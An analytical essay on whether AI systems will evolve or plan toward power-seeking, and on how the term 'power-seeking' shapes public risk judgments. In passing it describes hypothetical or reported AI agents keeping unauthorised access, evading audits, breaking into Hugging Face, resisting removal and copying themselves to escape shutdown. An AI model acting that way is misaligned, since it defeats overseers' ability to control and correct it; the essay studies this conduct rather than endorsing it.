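Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make AI systems selfish. Dog breeding meets the conditions too. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal sense of natural selection to show that AI systems will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which variants reproduce.

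Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. AI systems would "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and armies may want lethal AI.

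One objection is that firms under competitive pressure may produce systems nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite fierce competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt the airline Pan Am. But an agent that leaves a session open is easier to miss than a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are opaque to their designers, and compare this with plant breeding before genetics, when breeders chose plants without understanding heredity and sometimes got poisonous potatoes. They conclude that opacity doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. Their example also shows that people can fully control reproduction and still get a trait they didn't want.

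The office agents are domesticated by this standard, because managers decide on every copy. Access-keeping still spreads because the managers reward finished jobs and ignore access. If they checked for it, they could stop it fairly easily. Deleting just under 5 per cent of the access-keeping copies each round would cancel the variant's advantage. Deleting 10 per cent would cut its relative growth per round from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so its share would fall from 57 per cent back to 1 per cent in about 86 rounds. Domestication therefore protects people well against traits they can see and are willing to penalise, but much less well against other traits.

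Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raised further objections. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds to their main points.

They argue that nobody centrally controls models that anyone can download and modify. One group may select for obedience, but others may then select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, and that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without any central programme. This is a fair answer to the claim that such selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about power-seeking, because users with very different purposes may all prefer agents that get past obstacles.

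Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't make the animals harder to control, while developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But access to other computers doesn't help a chess program win under the rules its developers use to score it. An office agent can do better with such access, so the chess example is weak evidence of how selection will affect office agents.

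Another objection is that a system that understands what its developers are selecting for might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument was supposed to explain. They are right that hiding a motive doesn't explain where it came from. But in Christiano's account, a few influence-seeking policies could appear among the huge number that training tries, just as a mutation can arise before selection favours it. Boudry and Friederich set aside cases where selfishness doesn't build up gradually because they don't consider them Darwinian. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but such cases could still be dangerous.

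Boudry also argues that deception currently lowers a system's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this, though it came only after the attack.

In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. That principle may justify acting now, but it is not evidence that AI systems are close to escaping control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a set of agents has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying.

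### Pathogens and computer viruses

Pathogens and computer viruses spread by copying themselves, but Carlsmith does not count them as power-seekers, because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. He also expects harm from systems that don't seek power to be easier to limit, because they won't try to keep the power they have when people try to stop them.

He is right about agency, since a bacterium that survives an antibiotic did not predict the treatment or prepare for it. But a population can be very hard to get rid of even if none of its members tries to survive. Boudry gives the example of human infectious diseases, of which people have eradicated only smallpox after centuries of effort. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and colleagues expect imperfect controls on evolving AI to have the same effect.

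Computer viruses also show the limits of this kind of resistance. Programmers design some of them to change their own code so that antivirus programs don't recognise them. Defenders then update the antivirus programs, and Boudry says this has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. He expects feral AI systems to lead to a similar arms race. The comparison may understate the danger of a virus that can plan, because it would not need a programmer to write the next version.

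### How quickly a selected tendency resists

Suppose the company's audit now deletes 10 per cent of ordinary access-keeping agents each round. One agent in 10,000 happens to keep its access in a less visible way, which the audit catches only 1 per cent of the time. Each round, copying and deletion together multiply the number of such agents by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, relative to agents that give their access back. They would make up half the population after about 240 rounds, which is more than four years if a round lasts a week and ten days if it lasts an hour.

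A planner could get around the audit the first time it encountered it. If access was still worth having, the planner would try another route in the same run, which is what a rerouting test is meant to detect. Another route would also spread through the population of copied agents eventually, but only if some agent already happened to use one, and only as fast as managers copied agents.

Selection also has no foresight. A variant that gives up access now to earn trust and gain more access later is at a disadvantage in the meantime, and may disappear before the gain arrives. A planner can accept that loss because it expects the gain. So a power-seeking habit produced by selection gives people more warning and more time to respond than a capable planner would, provided each round lasts long enough for them to notice the change.

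However, AI development may combine planning and selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing the paper by Müller and colleagues, notes that AI systems could pass on traits they acquire during use and improve by design, without waiting for random changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for improving coding agents, a language model writes new versions of an agent and tests them. Boudry notes that humans chose the benchmarks, so this is still breeding. But the variation is no longer random, and a language model that identified why an audit had caught one version could write the next version to avoid detection. A population of agents developed this way might resist almost as quickly as a single planner.

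### A definition or an explanation

One could try to define power-seeking by its history. Biologists may say that the function of a heart is to pump blood, since animals have hearts now because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, a behaviour would be power-seeking if systems show it now because it gave earlier systems power, which helped them spread. The office agents would then seek power, although none of them plans to.

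This definition gives strange results in new cases. An agent that works out for the first time that an administrator's password would help it, and then steals one, would not count as seeking power, because the behaviour has no history of selection. The first office agent that kept its access would not count either, but its thousandth copy would, even if both ran the same code. The definition is therefore of little use to an engineer who wants to predict what an agent will do, because it classifies identical agents differently and excludes an agent that arrives at power-seeking by planning.

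One could also say that the population seeks power even though its members don't. Dennett's account gives this some support, since treating the population as though it wanted access might predict how it changes over hundreds of rounds. Carlsmith's definition would still exclude the population, because it doesn't choose what to do by predicting what access will bring.

Selection is more useful for explaining power-seeking than for defining it, and it can also explain behaviour that gains power but that nobody would call seeking. It can explain why schemers survive training and why a prompt that leaves sessions open becomes popular. If the company's agents are schemers, changing how managers copy them may only teach them to behave well when managers are looking. If the agents only have a habit of keeping access, managers can reverse its spread by counting that habit against an agent when they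 decide what to copy.

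## What the word "power-seeking" suggests, and how it affects risk judgments

AI office agents that never close their sessions can accumulate a great deal of access, but few people would call an office worker power-hungry for forgetting to log out. Someone who reads in a newspaper that AI systems are "power-seeking" will probably picture neither case. She may picture a tyrant, and then become more frightened than the evidence justifies or dismiss the whole idea as silly.

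### Ambition, greed and a backup copy

People who call a colleague power-seeking are usually criticising her character. The word suggests that she enjoys control or wants more than her share of it, that she has been like this for years, and that other people lose when she wins. Carlsmith acknowledges that people connect many forms of power-seeking with "greed, ambition, or voraciousness", and with goals that have no natural limit, such as maximising something across all of space and time.

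Carlsmith's definition requires none of this. A system can meet it by briefly seeking a small amount of access as a means to a mundane goal. His examples of unintended power-seeking include overpowering humans, but also making backup copies and increasing people's reliance on the system. Suppose an agent makes one unauthorised copy of itself before a risky software update because its objectives give too much weight to finishing its task. Carlsmith's term covers this, but the everyday phrase fits the agent poorly because it suggests a habitual drive for power rather than a single minor act.

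Readers who take "power-seeking" in its everyday sense may infer from a single stolen password that an AI has a lasting desire for control. Others, who find it absurd that a machine could have such a desire, may dismiss a well-documented theft.

### "Options-seeking"

Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking". He reasons that if a system favours some outcomes over others, then, other things equal, having more options makes it more likely that it can reach one it favours.

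The table compares what three descriptions of the office assistant's search for an administrator's password would suggest to an ordinary reader. The comparison is based on everyday English usage, not a survey.

| Description | Motive | Persistence | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Power-seeking" | Wants control, perhaps for its own sake | A lasting trait | Other people lose control |
| "Options-seeking" | Wants to keep its choices open for some later purpose | Until it has made its choice | None in particular |
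| "Looked for a password nobody had given it" | None stated | One occasion | A broken rule, which may or may not matter |

The term "options-seeking" avoids the suggestion of greed. A student who chooses a broad degree is seeking options, and nobody feels threatened by her. But the term also hides conflict. When the electrical grid system resists removal, it keeps its own options open by taking away the engineers' option to remove it. A reader told only that the system was "options-seeking" would not guess that anyone had lost anything.

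The phrase can also be inaccurate. The grid system might trade its access to a dozen minor computers for a position from which nobody could remove it. It would then have fewer options but more power over the outcome it was pursuing.

The new term "options-seeking" does not answer the objection that the definition presupposes goals, because it keeps the word "seeking", which is what the objection is about. "Power-gaining" drops the implied goal but still sounds threatening. It suits the agents that never close their sessions, since they gain access whether or not they want it. The plain description of the password search does not sound threatening, although "looked for" still implies an aim.

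### Whether the fear projects human drives

Some critics think the fear of power-seeking AI really comes from the phrase's associations. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws. It helped our ancestors gain social dominance and so have offspring, which is why we associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems did not go through natural selection, they add, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

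They add that we might never have made this connection if we had descended from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in 2018, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Pinker denied that intelligent agents must turn into "ruthless conquistadors", and joked that women are already an example of an advanced intelligence without this defect. The writer Maciej Ceglowski instead blamed the culture of Silicon Valley. He called the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects of AI systems a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that believers there seemed to be following themselves.

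Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection do not address the argument, which is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system with problematic objectives has an incentive to gain it. This reasoning does not depend on the claim that AI systems will seek power because humans do. Stuart Russell's slogan is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and a coffee robot could work this out without fearing death.

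The male elephants fit this reply quite well, since they fight where dominance benefits them. But they did not have to work out that it would, because natural selection gave them the drive. An AI system would have to see for itself that power is useful, or acquire the habit of seeking it in training. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone supplies neither a goal nor a drive. But they also say that people will set the goals, and the argument from usefulness starts from a system that already has goals.

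The agents that broke into Hugging Face also sought access without trying to dominate anyone. They were mainly trying to learn how a test scorer worked.

Another reply is that instrumental convergence is itself an analogy with living things. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under external control, and so need not develop ambitions of their own. That may well be true, but Carlsmith's argument concerns systems whose objectives have gone wrong, so the reply helps only if designers can reliably prevent such failures.

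In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" causes confusion because we happen to use it for two different things. One is the drives of evolved creatures, which are the same in every context and come with a sense of self. The other is the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. The first kind is close to what the strong reading of "power-seeking" requires. But the two kinds do not cover every case, because a system could have a narrow target that lasts only an hour and still plan around obstacles to it.

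Carlsmith takes a different version of the evolutionary objection more seriously. Evolution often selected for power-seeking, whereas developers will be trying to remove it, so it may be fairly easy to train capable planners that do not seek power in unintended ways. But he notes that some training methods, such as those in which many agents compete, resemble evolution. He also observes that the objections from human nature may be in tension, since one is that people are not especially power-seeking and the other is an explanation of why they are.

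Projection can still distort a forecast that starts from the usefulness of power. Take Carlsmith's inequality for an attempt at even odds, *A* − *I* − *F* > 2*S*, and set the system's inhibitions (*I*) at 10, its aversion to failure (*F*) at 40 and the value of its best alternative (*S*) at 20. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the system values the power (*A*) at more than 90. Someone who imagines the system as a tyrant may set *A* at 100 without noticing, but a system that wants power only to finish a report might value it at 30. Both values give the system some incentive to seek power, but only the first makes the attempt worthwhile.

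In conversation, people can easily move from saying that survival is useful for an AI's goals to saying that the AI wants to survive as humans do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes how researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email saying that the company no longer wanted this and was therefore shutting it down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's writer asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he described what a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise. His answer was based on the usefulness of survival, which the phrase "like we do" had obscured.

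### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976) criticized this kind of language in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complaining that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Such names are harmless in ordinary programming, where everyone knows how to do the job. But a researcher who calls his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he has to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 did part of the work of understanding. Failing that, the name should describe what the program does, such as finding where two networks of nodes intersect.

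In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) quotes this at length and applies it to the vocabulary of AI safety. His list of suggestive terms includes "agents", "reward", "objectives" and "power-seeking". This is partly self-criticism, since Turner led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such word games. He grants that some of the terms are useful but thinks they still distort people's reasoning.

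McDermott's test works well on Turner's theorem. Suppose POWER were renamed G0034, so that the theorem read "for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to move towards states with more G0034". The mathematics would be the same, but readers would ask what G0034 was. Once they learned that it was the average value an optimal agent could obtain, they would want a further argument connecting it to people losing control of machines. Thorstad says this argument is missing, and the name POWER makes the gap easier to overlook.

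Carlsmith's inference from planning to power-seeking does better on this test. If we replace "power" with "an administrator's password" throughout, we have the same reason to expect the system to try to get it. But the inference depends on the claim that the system plans, which needs evidence whatever we call the resulting behaviour.

Turner also says much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "subtle word games". In the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*, a critic agreed that the terms are suggestive but said this was hardly evidence for the larger claim. Turner said he believed the claim but had not meant the essay to support it. The two then disagreed about an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Turner thought relied heavily on the word "reward". The critic said the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

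Another commenter recommended objecting to bad arguments and leaving the words alone. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and he does not want to prove each time that he is not talking about a machine's inner anticipation. Turner answered that he concludes people are confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that match the words they use. A third commenter warned that long technical replacements can give a false impression of understanding. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of agency, and the phrase "trained by reinforcement learning" does not provide one.

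It seems better to substitute a neutral term at the step where an argument appears to gain force, as the critic did with "reward", than to ban words. The substitution shows whether the argument depended on the original word, and people can keep using a convenient term.

### Experiments on trust

The best-known experiment on whether such language changes ordinary readers' minds measured trust. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of similar products, 16 in all, including a legal adviser and a drone system. They wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. For each pair, the 954 participants saw a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, and chose which product they would trust more.

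Across two studies, when participants thought of themselves as users, they chose the human-like description over the plain one 51.0 per cent of the time (2,544 of 4,985 choices), which is consistent with chance (p = .14). When they were asked which product would give its users better output, they chose the human-like description 50.9 per cent of the time.

Some of the smaller results varied by product. Of the four types of human-like wording, the closest to "seeking" presented the product as an agent that monitors, collects or chooses. With this wording, participants picked drones 43 per cent of the time and personal assistants 56 per cent of the time. An independent drone may be less welcome than an independent assistant. But Inie and colleagues made 16 such comparisons for personal trust, and chance alone would produce about one result at the usual threshold of significance, so both results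 need to be replicated.

The forced choice also limits what the experiment can show. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products and picked the one they distrusted less. If human-like language made everyone slightly more wary of AI in general, this design would not detect it.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative American sample over 12 months and identified 20 dominant ones. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. This was a survey, so it cannot show that the metaphors caused the attitudes, since a person who already distrusts AI companies is more likely to call AI a thief.

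### Experiments on perceived risk

Results about trust do not automatically apply to perceived risk. Someone who reads that an assistant "understands what you need" may trust it more with her diary and also think it more able to resist shutdown. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) treats trust and risk perception as separate responses to how human a chatbot seems, and cites earlier work in which more human-like systems raised perceived risk, depending on their design. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a survey of 1,099 American adults, also treats trust and perceived risk as separate predictors of support for slowing AI development.

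Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on written descriptions, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, and 815 passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. Participants given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read about "the mechanisms behind them". The remaining 97 read articles about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including some about humans losing control of AI.

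Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The result for the competence of AI teachers was inconclusive. The articles about danger changed some opinions. For views of AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions changed than if they did not. For confidence in safety testing, they were about 37 times more probable.

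This is reasonable evidence that swapping "think" for "mechanisms" in a neutral article has little effect on readers within an hour, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control. On that question, the results were inconclusive both for the texts about language models alone and for the articles about danger. If explicit warnings did not clearly change people's answers, the questions may have been too insensitive, or that group too small, to detect the effect of a single word. Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure over a longer period might also matter.

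Readers may supply the human qualities themselves, which could explain the null result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. If people do this with shapes and no words, they may still see human qualities in a chatbot that is described plainly. The overview still regards language as important. It notes that an active verb, as in "ChatGPT says", presents the system as an agent, and it sorts 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five groups, from misunderstanding to effects on institutions.

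### An experiment on the phrase itself

None of these studies tested the phrase "power-seeking". Unlike "think", it suggests danger as well as describing what a model does, so its effect could be closer to that of the alarming articles.

An experiment could divide 2,400 people into three groups and have them all read about the office assistant's 200 searches for passwords. The text would call the behaviour "power-seeking" for one group, "options-seeking" for another and "looking for passwords" for the third. Half of each group would read that the assistant tried somewhere else whenever a search failed, and the other half that it always checked the same three folders and stopped. Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant is to get in if the engineers move the passwords.

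The answer should be higher for the assistant that tries other places, so the experiment could show whether a label helps people tell the two assistants apart or only makes them more worried about both. Suppose the average estimates were 60 and 40 with the plain wording. If they were 75 and 55 with "power-seeking", the label would have raised both by 15 points without helping people tell the assistants apart. If they were 75 and 35, it would have helped. With 400 people in each of the six groups, and answers that typically vary by about 25 points, the experiment could probably detect a 7-point change in the gap between the two averages.

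Participants should answer separate questions about how much they trust the assistant and how likely it is to resist shutdown. Some should also read Carlsmith's definition first, because researchers who use the term "power-seeking" often assume that defining it removes its associations.

### What neutral wording can hide

Plain language can mislead people into worrying too little. Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from nuclear contamination on the grounds that a power-seeking system works against the people trying to stop it, and plain language can leave this out. Suppose a hospital's log records that an agent caused "an unexpected change in permissions". The staff will probably restore the old settings and close the case. If the agent made the change because it needed the access, it may try to regain it the next day by another route, and the staff would have no reason to expect this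 from the log.

A neutral term can also presuppose an answer, as "UNDERSTAND" did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives "remain grounded in human design and use". The term sensibly avoids implying human motives. But when somebody alleges misaligned power-seeking, the dispute is about whether the system's objectives are still the ones its designers gave it, and calling the system an agentic tool assumes that they are.

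The same overview reports a theory that people see agents everywhere because missing a real predator may be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one does little harm. Engineers face a similar choice. If investigating an incident takes an hour and missing a real plan would lose them 1,000 hours, it is worth investigating whenever the chance of a plan is above 1 in 1,000. This justifies looking into the incident but doesn't make a plan any more likely, and engineers who treat all 200 password searches as plots may soon stop reading the alerts.

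An incident report can avoid both mistakes by separating what happened from what engineers predict. It might record that the assistant searched three folders for an administrator's password, then add that the engineers expect it to look elsewhere if they move the password. If they move it and the assistant gives up, they can delete the prediction without changing the account of the search.
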